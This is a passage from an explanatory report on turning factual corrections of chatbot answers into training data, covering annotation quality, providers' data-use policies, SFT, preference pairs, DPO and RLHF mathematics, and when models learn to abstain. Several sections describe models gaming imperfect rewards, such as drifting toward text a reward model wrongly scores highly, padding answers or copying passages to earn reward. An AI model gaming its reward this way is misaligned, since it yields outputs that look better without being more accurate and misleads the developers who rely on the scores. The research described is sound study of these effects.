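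Cost estimates made from outside a project may be unreliable. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) estimates that labeling the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost roughly $3,000, compared with $535 for having GPT-4o label the paper's own dataset. Two annotators labeled each of the 5,934 answers in that part of RAGTruth, and Niu and colleagues paid them $25 an hour. At that rate, $3,000 would cover about 36 seconds per annotator per answer, barely enough time to read it.

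### Second reviews and unresolved cases

In double review, a second person checks or repeats the work of the first. For RAGTruth, two people labeled every answer separately, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably, which is called adjudication. Bekhouche and colleagues had two research assistants check records that a subject expert had already annotated, and sent doubtful cases back to the expert. This takes less work than annotating everything twice, but someone who sees a finished label may be inclined to accept it, which could partly explain the high kappa figures. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual dataset, worked independently and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a decision. Their average kappa was 0.83.

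A second review should look for false corrections as well as missed errors. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project with native English speakers who had approval rates above 90% on earlier jobs. Only 24% of them passed a test with obvious answers. Experts later rechecked 20 annotations of each error type and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. A model trained on those marks without further checking would learn to avoid many correct statements. Agreement between reviewers only partly protects against this, since two people can make the same mistake.

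Some claims remain unsettled after every reasonable search, so the record needs a separate status for them. Mishra and colleagues distinguish invented items, which the annotator can establish don't exist, from unverifiable claims, which the web neither supports nor contradicts, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi enjoys singing to his family. Niu and colleagues labeled a detail a hallucination if the model added it and the supplied text didn't contain it. If the detail might still be true, they also marked it "implicit_true", which lets other users of the data decide whether to count it. This labeling works for closed-domain tasks, where the instruction is to stay within the text. For an open question, a lack of support in one source is weak evidence that the claim is false.

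An entry with the status "cannot be verified" should list what the reviewer searched and when, and leave the error type blank. The reviewer can still recommend removing the claim or adding a warning, as long as the record doesn't present that edit as proof of an error. *MagTrace* likewise doesn't score uncertain matches as errors. It left 41 of 589 citations out of its results because the nearest title in the databases was too close to reject and too different to accept. In a correction record it is better to keep such cases, because a reviewer with access to another archive may be able to settle them later.

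## How does a correction become training data?

Before converting a finished record such as number 0417 into a training item or holding it back as a test, a developer needs permission to use it and has to remove personal details and duplicates. The developer should also find out why the model made the error, because the remedy depends on the cause.

### Whose corrections reach training

Whether a company may train on a conversation depends mainly on the type of account. On consumer accounts, OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out, and if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-down, it may still train on that conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and it may also train on any conversation the user rates, which it stores for up to five years. Anthropic's *How do you use personal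 data in model training* lists ratings as a separate ground for training, so the company can apparently train on a rated chat even if the user has not allowed training on ordinary chats.

For Google's consumer Gemini apps, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, holds a copy of the privacy page dated 29 April 2026. If the "Keep Activity" setting is on, Google saves the user's chats and feedback and uses them to improve its services, which includes training generative models. Human reviewers see some of this material. Notebookcheck quotes Google's rule that reviewed chats stay on file for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. (Google updated the privacy page again in August 2026.)

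The default is different for businesses. OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) unless the organisation opts in. An organisation that opts in can share feedback, test data or whole API exchanges. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial data by default either, but it may use conversations that an employee rates. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the rating buttons off. In Google's Workspace products, users can flag an answer as "not factually correct". Google uses this feedback to track satisfaction, fix bugs and improve safety features, but not to train the models behind those products.

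So the people most likely to keep careful records contribute the least by default. A newspaper that employs staff to check quotations probably has a business account, and its version of record 0417 stays in its own database unless it opts in or trains a model itself. The provider mostly receives consumer ratings from outside, and these contain little evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic say only that they may train on a rated conversation, so a user can't assume that a particular correction has any effect.

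### Filtering and diagnosis

Providers remove some personal information before training. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets. Names are harder to filter from factual corrections, because a name may be private or may be the point of the correction. Record 0417 replaces one name with another, so a filter that blanked out every name would erase the correction.

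Duplicate reports can give some errors too much weight. If 300 users report the Russell answer, 300 copies in the training data would count for far more than an equally serious error that one person noticed. The developer can merge the copies into one record and keep the number of reports, which helps show how often people meet the error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes similar filtering for an evaluation, in which the company removed prompts that contained personal information, were very short or were overly common.

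The next step is to diagnose the cause of the error. A model with web search can fail because the search never found a page with the right answer. In that case, training the model to say "Korzybski" would not fix the search. If the right page was in the model's input and the answer contradicts it, the model misread its source, which is a closed-domain error. Checking for this is possible only if the reviewer saved the text that the model received. Example-LM 3, the invented model in record 0417, had no search tool and no supplied text, so the remaining question is whether it had learned the fact.

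Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, developed a way to estimate this. They put each question to a model in ten prompts, each of which began with a different random set of four similar questions and their answers. For each prompt they took one answer in which the software always picked the most probable next piece of text, and 16 answers in which it chose partly at random. That makes 170 answers per question. They sorted facts into four groups by how often the answers were right:

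| Group | Most probable answers | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on a large set of short factual questions. The "Unknown" label was mostly accurate, since the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly even after further training on other questions. When the researchers used fewer than ten prompts, they labeled more questions "Unknown" that the model could answer. Testing one record this way takes little compute, but sorting the full dataset required the model to generate more than 15 million answers.

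If Example-LM 3 names Korzybski in some of its 170 answers, the model has already learned the fact and the reviewer has corrected a sporadic error. If it never names him, it probably hasn't learned the fact. The two errors in the record need separate tests because the model may have learned who wrote the line but not the title of the book.

### One record, four items

A developer can convert record 0417 into several kinds of item, and each has a different effect:

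| Item | Content | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| SFT target | The prompt and the corrected answer | To write this answer to this prompt |
| Preference pair | The prompt, the corrected answer marked as better and the original marked as worse | That one answer should score higher than the other |
| Passage-level label | The original answer, with characters 0 to 16 marked as a misattribution and 58 to 128 as a fabrication | Which parts of the answer are wrong, and in what way |
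| Test question | "Whose line is it that the map is not the territory?", with Alfred Korzybski as the accepted answer | Nothing, because the model never trains on it |

Training on the SFT target makes the corrected text more probable after the prompt. The Russell answer doesn't appear in this item, so the training gives no specific signal about what was wrong with it. Besides the fact, the model may learn to answer such questions in general with a name and a full source, even when it has no source to give.

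A preference pair includes the error but doesn't mark where it is. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, or to train the language model directly through direct preference optimization (DPO). In record 0417, the two answers differ in the author, the source and the length of the reference. A reward model could therefore learn to favour short references instead of true ones.

Pairs that differ in only one respect reduce this risk. One pair could contrast "Alfred Korzybski wrote that the map is not the territory" with the same sentence about Russell, with no references in either answer. Another could name Korzybski in both answers and contrast a citation of his book with a citation of about the same length for an invented article. The developer could also prefer an answer that names Korzybski and states that it has no source over one with an invented source. That would teach the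 model to abstain only on the part it can't support.

The passage-level label can train a program that detects errors, or a reward model that scores an answer piece by piece. The words between the two faulty passages count as correct, so the language model doesn't lose reward for them. But the language model could also keep its reward by leaving out the author.

Test questions and near-copies of them have to stay out of training, because the model may otherwise answer correctly only by memorising the words. Some test questions should be rewordings of corrected ones, to check whether a correction works beyond the original prompt. Others should come from records that the developer left out of training entirely, to check whether the model makes fewer errors in general. The test set should also include questions that the model answered correctly before training, because training on corrections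 can cause it to start getting them wrong.

### Pipelines that developers have described

The best-known account of corrections becoming training data is in the GPT-4 system card, a safety document published with the technical report in 2023. OpenAI used different methods for open-domain and closed-domain errors. For open-domain errors, it collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, gathered more labeled comparisons, and trained its reward models on these. Users didn't have to write a correction when they flagged a conversation, because the comparisons showed which answer was better.

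For closed-domain errors, GPT-4 produced the pairs itself in a loop:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it lists none, the process moves on.
3. It receives the prompt, the answer and the list, and rewrites the answer without the hallucinations.
4. It checks the new answer in the same way as the old one. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

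OpenAI mixed these pairs into the reward model's training data. The loop can produce many pairs without human labor, but only GPT-4 checks whether the preferred answer is free of hallucinations. If GPT-4 misses an error in both checks, the reward model learns to prefer an answer that contains the error. If GPT-4 flags a true statement, the reward model may learn to prefer an answer that omits the statement.

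This method suits closed-domain errors because the text needed to check the answer is in the prompt. For the question about the map, GPT-4 would have had to check the Russell answer using the same weights that might have produced it. OpenAI reports better factuality after using both methods but doesn't separate their contributions. OpenAI also withholds details of how it built its datasets, so outsiders can't tell how many user flags led to a comparison.

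Written critiques also have to be converted into training data. Scheurer and colleagues collected critiques of 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. For each one, a language model received the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote five revised summaries. The same model then scored each revision on whether it followed the critique, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write that revision from the post alone, so that it learned to produce the improved summary without first receiving a critique.

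The summaries improved with more feedback and were at least as good as those from fine-tuning on human-written summaries. When the researchers also used a reward model trained on comparisons to choose the best of 64 outputs, human evaluators preferred the result to a human-written summary about 50.8% of the time. These figures measure overall preference, not how many factual errors the training removed.

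The two automatic steps were also less reliable than the headline result suggests. In a separate test, models were told to remove specific words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence in 38.5% of cases, and the next largest in 8.2%. The model's choice among revisions beat a random one 56% of the time, while picking the longest revision did so 65% of the time. For record 0417, a model given the critique "this article does not exist" could follow it by inventing a different article, so someone would still have to check the revision.

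Meta has tried retraining a chatbot on feedback from the public. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3 to users in the United States, who could give any message a thumbs-down and choose a reason, such as "off-topic" or "nonsensical". Meta later trained an updated version on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. Some people had tried to trick the chatbot into bad behaviour, so the researchers also had to find ways to keep it from learning from them.

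In 2025, researchers at Meta proposed a method for turning users' replies into training data without rating buttons. If a user replies that an answer is unsatisfactory, a model rewrites the answer based on that reply, and the rewrite and the original can form a preference pair. This was an experiment using existing logs of chatbot conversations, not a running service. If the user's objection is mistaken, the method could mark a correct answer as the rejected one in the pair.

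### When training on the right answer backfires

Every complete record contains a verified answer, so a developer could turn them all into SFT targets, but several researchers had suspected that this could increase hallucination. A model trained to state facts that it never learned in pretraining may pick up a general habit of answering without any basis. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, keeping the number of training examples fixed and varying the share from the Unknown group. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers therefore used falling accuracy as a measure of hallucination.

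The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer but answered the separate questions less accurately than a model trained on the known examples alone. This gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

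Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy (in percent) well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

By this formula, learning the Unknown facts in a dataset where they make up half the examples lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with such a dataset fell by about that much, from 43.0% when training stopped early to 38.8% after 50 passes. In the worst case, a dataset made up entirely of Unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the base model had always got right fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes.

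The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues kept seven types of fact out of training and found the same pattern on them, though with smaller effects. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it worse at naming the founders of organisations. A developer who tests only the corrected questions would miss this.

Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but largely because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so it does little for corrections meant to supply missing knowledge. Removing Unknown examples has the same limitation. The best training examples were MaybeKnown facts, which the model sometimes got right. Training on these instead of HighlyKnown facts raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown questions. This suggests that SFT is better suited to correcting sporadic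 errors than to adding missing knowledge.

Another option is to keep the Unknown questions but change their target to "I don't know". With the half-and-half dataset and early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. This is higher than the earlier 43.0% because the model answered fewer questions. Over all test questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%, while wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. The change is worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm, as an invented reference in a published article probably does. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

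All of these results come from one model and questions with short answers. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test longer texts, mixtures of tasks or preference methods such as DPO. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models with up to 8 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it knew well. In the representative results, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data didn't include the new facts.

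Kaplan and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was to train only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. Test accuracy stayed at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% under ordinary SFT, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. This method is useful for teaching a model how to format references, for example, but not for teaching it a missing author.

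The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while limiting how much its other answers change. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on both old and new facts and penalized it whenever its probabilities for the next piece of text moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as under ordinary SFT. RLHF uses a related penalty, the KL penalty, to keep a model close to its starting version.

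Self-distillation also worked on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers that contains facts only incidentally. Ordinary SFT on 15,000 examples left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest level in any run. With self-distillation the gap was 1.7 points, and the model followed instructions about as well. The experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it is uncertain how much applies to the far larger models behind current chatbots.

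The two papers differ on what causes the harm. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to answer without relying on its existing knowledge, since the harm reached unrelated questions. Kaplan and colleagues attributed most of it to interference, in which changing the weights to store a new fact disturbs similar facts stored nearby. They tested this by teaching models invented facts about two kinds of made-up names. After learning that "Bergadena", which sounds like a real city, was in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting.

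If the model had simply learned to make up answers, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. The result is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't completely rule out the earlier explanation, because a model could learn to guess about odd-looking codes without guessing about cities.

Interference would be a problem for corrections of misattributions, which contain many ordinary names that resemble others the model has learned. If Example-LM 3 sometimes names Korzybski, the corrected answer in record 0417 is a reasonable SFT target. If it never does, ordinary SFT may teach it this fact but make it less accurate on others. Self-distillation reduces that loss of accuracy. The developer can also train the model to abstain, or put the fact in a document for the model to look up.

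## How does RLHF change what the model says?

SFT raises the probability of answers someone else wrote. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this fixes a factual error depends heavily on how often the model already gives the right answer.

### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages and published the formulas. They began with SFT, using about 13,000 prompts and example answers from their contractors. After one pass through this data, the model's predictions on held-out examples began to get worse, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving, so training continued for 16 passes. Those ratings measured overall preference, so they may not have revealed the loss of accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues later found after long training on unfamiliar facts.

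The next stage produced the reward model, from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers took an SFT model, removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and trained the rest to output a single number. Training minimizes this loss:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other answer in the pair. The reward model, with weights θ, gives answer y the score r_θ(x, y). K is the number of answers in a ranking, C(K,2) is the number of pairs they form, and E is an average over the comparison data. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a difference in scores into a probability. All logarithms are natural.

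Suppose the reward model scores the Korzybski answer 1 point higher than the Russell answer. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a reviewer will prefer the Korzybski answer. If the reviewer does, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the Russell answer were 1 point ahead, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which tends to raise the scores of preferred answers and lower those of rejected ones.

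The loss depends only on differences in score, which measure how reliably reviewers prefer one answer to another, not how serious a fault is. If 95% of reviewers prefer the answer with the neater layout, the score gap is 2.9 points. If only 60% prefer an answer with a real reference to one with an invented reference, because the rest didn't check, the gap is 0.4. InstructGPT's reward models also predicted preferences imperfectly. In a test with five groups of contractors, they were right 72.4% of the time for the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the remaining group.

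The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives one of 31,000 prompts, which have no human labels, and writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to increase

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

The weights being trained are φ. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under the SFT model it started from. The first average is over the model's own answers. The second is over passages z from the original pretraining text, and γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting those passages well. Ouyang and colleagues added this last term because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

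The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model in training gives an answer twice the probability that the SFT model gave it, the penalty on that answer is β log 2. On average the penalty is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. Without the penalty, the model in training could drift towards strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also keeps the model's answers varied, so it doesn't settle on a single high-scoring reply.

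The developer can repeat the last two stages with fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from SFT models, so its reward model was trained on relatively few errors that appear only after reinforcement learning.

### Two models that name the wrong author

If the reward model is fixed and γ is zero, the probabilities that maximize the objective have an exact formula:

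π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the new probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* gives a short proof that π_new maximizes the objective. It rewrites the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the model in training and π_new. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two are equal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

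Suppose that, when asked the question about the map, the model can only name the wrong author, name the right one, or abstain. The reward model scores these answers −1, +1 and 0, respectively. Under the logistic function, these scores mean that reviewers would prefer the right author to the wrong one 88% of the time, and abstention to the wrong author 73% of the time. The table applies the formula, with β set to 0.5, to two models. One has a sporadic error and already names Korzybski, the right author, in 30% of its answers. The other has barely learned the fact and names him in 0.1%.

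| | Wrong author | Right author | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Factor, exp(reward / 0.5) | 0.135 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Sporadic error: before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Before × factor | 0.081 | 2.217 | 0.100 |
| Sporadic error: after | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Missing fact: before | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Before × factor | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Missing fact: after | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

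(Each "after" row divides the products above it by their sum, which is 2.398 for the sporadic error and 0.229 for the missing fact.)

RLHF nearly eliminates the sporadic error, although the model still gives the wrong name in about one answer in 30. When the model lacks the fact, RLHF boosts the right author by the same factor of 7.39, but that answer starts out so rare that it reaches only 3%. Most of the improvement comes from the model declining to answer, and it still names the wrong author more than half the time.

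The KL penalty explains why so much of the error remains. If the model always abstained, its average reward would rise from −0.50 in the "after" row to 0. But raising the probability of abstention from 0.10 to 1 would incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15. The penalty for the mixture in the table is only 0.24, so its total of −0.74 is higher than the −1.15 for constant abstention.

RLHF is therefore good at increasing how often the model states facts it already produces some of the time, and it can teach the model to abstain. It is a poor way to supply a missing fact, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. RLHF also can't eliminate an error completely, since no finite reward reduces its probability to zero.

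How strongly this holds depends on β. At 0.1, the factor for the right author is about 22,000, and under the formula the model with the missing fact goes from 0.1% to more than 99% correct. In practice, the model has to write the right answer before the reward model can reward it. At a probability of 0.1%, it would take 693 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the right name at least once. If the model has never learned the fact, the right answer's probability may also start far below 0.1%. If it starts at one in ten million, the model ends up abstaining 98% of the time even with β at 0.1. A lower β also weakens the penalty, which gives the model more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

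### DPO as a shortcut

Direct preference optimization gets rid of the separate reward model by using the same formula in reverse. If the best probabilities follow from the rewards, the rewards can also be worked out from the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute for a real language model, because it involves every possible answer. But the pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the loss:

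loss_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The developer averages this loss over all the pairs. The numbers for the sporadic error show that the two routes agree. The right author's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.924, which gives 0.5 × log(0.924 / 0.30) = 0.56. The same calculation gives −1.44 for the wrong author. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between the rewards of +1 and −1.

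DPO also needs no new answers from the model during training, so the developer can raise the probability of a correction such as "Korzybski" directly, without waiting for the model to write it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler and more stable than RLHF with a reward model. The standard procedure draws both answers in a pair from the starting model, but a reviewer wrote the better answer in record 0417. When the original SFT model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a starting model on the preferred answers. For corrections, that step would be SFT on facts the model may not know, which can make it less accurate on other facts.

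The DPO loss can also fall while the right answer becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. A model trained to prefer Korzybski over Russell could start naming a third author, such as Whitehead, and nothing in the pair would discourage it.

Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* compares three open models' answers to 16 prompts before and after DPO. The answers after DPO keep the same facts but put them in a clearer order, with headings and lists. This fits the idea that preference training mostly works with what the model has already learned, though 16 prompts is a small sample. DPO also improved mathematics and coding in Tülu 3, one of the open models, so Lambert argues that such training changes more than style.

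### What the formula assumes

In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained that RLHF replaces what people really want with one approximation after another, and that the model can end up further from that goal at every step. The worked example leaves out most of these approximations.

The example assumes that the reward model always scores the right author highest, but a reward model that learned from mistaken reviewers could score a wrong author highest. It also allows only three answers. A real model can name many wrong authors, and the reward model may have learned from comparisons involving only a few of them.

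The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which a real run may never reach. Developers often stop early, because scores from the reward model can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool for preventing this, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point, and that PPO already limits the size of each step. If so, the final probabilities depend on when the developer stops as well as on β.

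Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for probabilities that can take any value, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on the map question may improve or worsen its answer to a question about another philosopher.

### One false sentence in ten

In the worked example, the error is the whole answer. Now suppose the model writes ten sentences, one of which names the wrong author, and the reward model's score is the average of +1 for each true sentence and −1 for each false one. An entirely true answer scores 1, and the answer with the error scores 0.8. With β at 0.5, this gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the true version by only 1.5, compared with 55 for the gap of 2 when the error was the whole answer. A model that initially wrote the false version twice as often as the true one would still write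 it more often after training.

A real reward model doesn't compute such an average. Reviewers may penalize one false sentence severely, or overlook it in a long answer that is otherwise good.

A single score also doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong. In ordinary RLHF, the algorithm assigns the reward model's score to the last token (piece of text) and gives the other tokens only the KL penalty. If nine good sentences make an answer better than the model's usual attempts despite a tenth that is false, the update can raise the probability of all ten. Over many answers, training can still come to favor versions without the false sentence if they score slightly higher, but this takes more attempts.

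Wu and colleagues addressed both problems by giving rewards within the answer. The reward for the token at position t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β log( P_θ(a_t|s_t) / P_init(a_t|s_t) )

Each type of error k has its own reward model R_k, with a weight w_k. R_k divides the answer y into segments, such as sentences, and scores each segment j. The factor 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 if position t is the end of that segment and 0 otherwise, so each score counts only at the end of its segment. The last term is the KL penalty for a single token a_t, where s_t is the text before it, and P_θ and P_init are the token's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model.

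For factual errors, each segment is a sentence. R_k is +1 if the reward model finds no error in the sentence and −1 if it finds one, and the weight is 0.5. The answer with one false sentence in ten therefore receives +0.5 after each true sentence and −0.5 after the false one. Replacing the false sentence with a true one raises the total reward by 1, whatever the answer's length. With β at 0.5, that multiplies the odds of the true version by 7.4 instead of 1.5.

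One of their experiments separates the effect of where rewards are placed from the effect of their total size. They used an automatic toxicity scorer to train GPT-2 to write less toxic text. One version received a single score at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence equal to the change in toxicity, and these rewards add up to the single score apart from a constant. Average toxicity, taking the worst of four outputs per prompt, was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with rewards after each sentence. Since the totals were equivalent, most of the difference presumably came from where the rewards were placed. However, toxicity is easier to score automatically than truth.

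Wu and colleagues studied factual errors in closed-domain question answering, where each question came with supporting passages. They trained two versions of T5-large, a small model by current standards. The first version received separate rewards for the relevance of each part of a sentence, the accuracy of each sentence and the completeness of the whole answer. The second received a single score from a reward model for overall preference. Human annotators found fewer factual errors in the first version's answers. Overall, they preferred the first version's answers in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

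Narrower questions also seem easier for a reward model to learn. The model for overall preference predicted the annotators' choice in 57.2% of pairs, not much better than chance, while one that compared only the completeness of the answers was right in 70.9%. The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Its mistakes often involved sentences that rephrased the passages freely, so a language model could earn reward more reliably by copying the passages.

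Adding up rewards by sentence encourages longer answers, because every additional true sentence increases the total. In this system, a separate reward for relevance discouraged padding. When the researchers removed it, answers became about 76% longer and copied heavily from the passages. When they removed the factual reward instead, the model tended to answer directly without using the passages, and it often hallucinated. Giving more weight to relevance made answers shorter and less factual. A developer who wants to correct false statements therefore needs to consider the other rewards when setting the factual one.

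### Can reinforcement learning teach a model when to abstain?

Reviewers can correct the model's answers to only a tiny share of the questions people ask. For the rest, it matters whether training teaches the model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. In a 2023 talk, Schulman argued that imitation teaches a model to guess, while reinforcement learning can teach it the limits of its knowledge.

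According to The Decoder, Schulman treats a pretrained model as containing a store of facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to use that store. If a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has this fact learns to report what is in the store. If an example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", a model that lacks this fact learns to give an answer anyway. The person who writes the example can't tell which is happening. An earlier essay, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, similarly argues that a model that imitates an expert copies the expert's confidence without having the expert's information.

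Schulman's remedy combines SFT with reinforcement learning. SFT can show the model how to express doubt, reject a false premise or admit a mistake. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so, because the reward depends on whether its own answer was right. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that some guesses may score well early in training, but invented answers will usually score badly in the long run.

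In the worked example, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Abstaining earns 0, so a model that maximizes expected reward should answer only when p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.75. Goldberg suggests a scheme of this kind, with a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors, but warns that it is hard to get right.

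The table supports part of Schulman's argument. The same three rewards cut abstention from 0.10 to 0.04 for the model that had largely learned the fact, and raised it to 0.44 for the one that hadn't. An SFT target would instead push both models in the same direction, towards answering if the target were "Korzybski" or towards abstaining if it were "I don't know".

But this works only if the model already abstains sometimes. Suppose the model with the missing fact initially gives a probability of 0.999 to the wrong author, 0.001 to the right one and zero to abstaining. After the same training, it still names the wrong author 95% of the time. To address this, Goldberg proposes using SFT first to teach the model to say "I don't know" in some cases.

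Reviewers also have to prefer abstention to a wrong answer. If they score both −1, the model with the missing fact ends up naming the wrong author 85% of the time. Schulman pointed out that RLHF rewards what people approve of, and that labelers may not have the information to check a claim. He also objected that a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, which makes it harder to teach a model precisely when to answer and when to abstain.

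The KL penalty can also hinder improvements in calibration. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* notes that the standard penalty treats a change that improves calibration like any other change. In the worked example, this is why the model with the missing fact doesn't abstain more often. The essay suggests designing a penalty that penalizes these improvements only lightly, and says that adjusting β probably wouldn't be enough.

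The table can't show whether a model will abstain on new questions. Before training, the model with the sporadic error named the wrong author twice as often as the right one, so abstaining would have earned more reward on average than answering. Training still led it to answer, because the rewards revealed which name was correct. On a new question with the same probabilities, it would have no rewards to learn from and would do better to abstain. To learn to abstain on such questions, it needs some internal sign of how reliable its answer is. Schulman believes models have one, at least for simple questions, but this is an empirical claim that the formula can't support.

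Schulman's evidence doesn't fully support Goldberg's claim that supervised training can't teach a model to answer factual questions truthfully and that RL is therefore necessary. The claim depends on developers not knowing which facts a model has learned, but Gekhman and colleagues could estimate this. When they used "I don't know" as the target answer for questions they classed as Unknown, SFT alone taught their model to abstain on many new questions. Their other experiments support Schulman's warning about training on unfamiliar facts, though the cause of the harm is disputed.

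A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected more directly that, in InstructGPT's own evaluation, the models with only SFT made up facts less often than those with RLHF. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model. Either way, InstructGPT's reward came from rankings of overall quality that prioritized helpfulness, not from the kind of scoring that Schulman's argument requires.

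## Does RLHF reduce factual errors?

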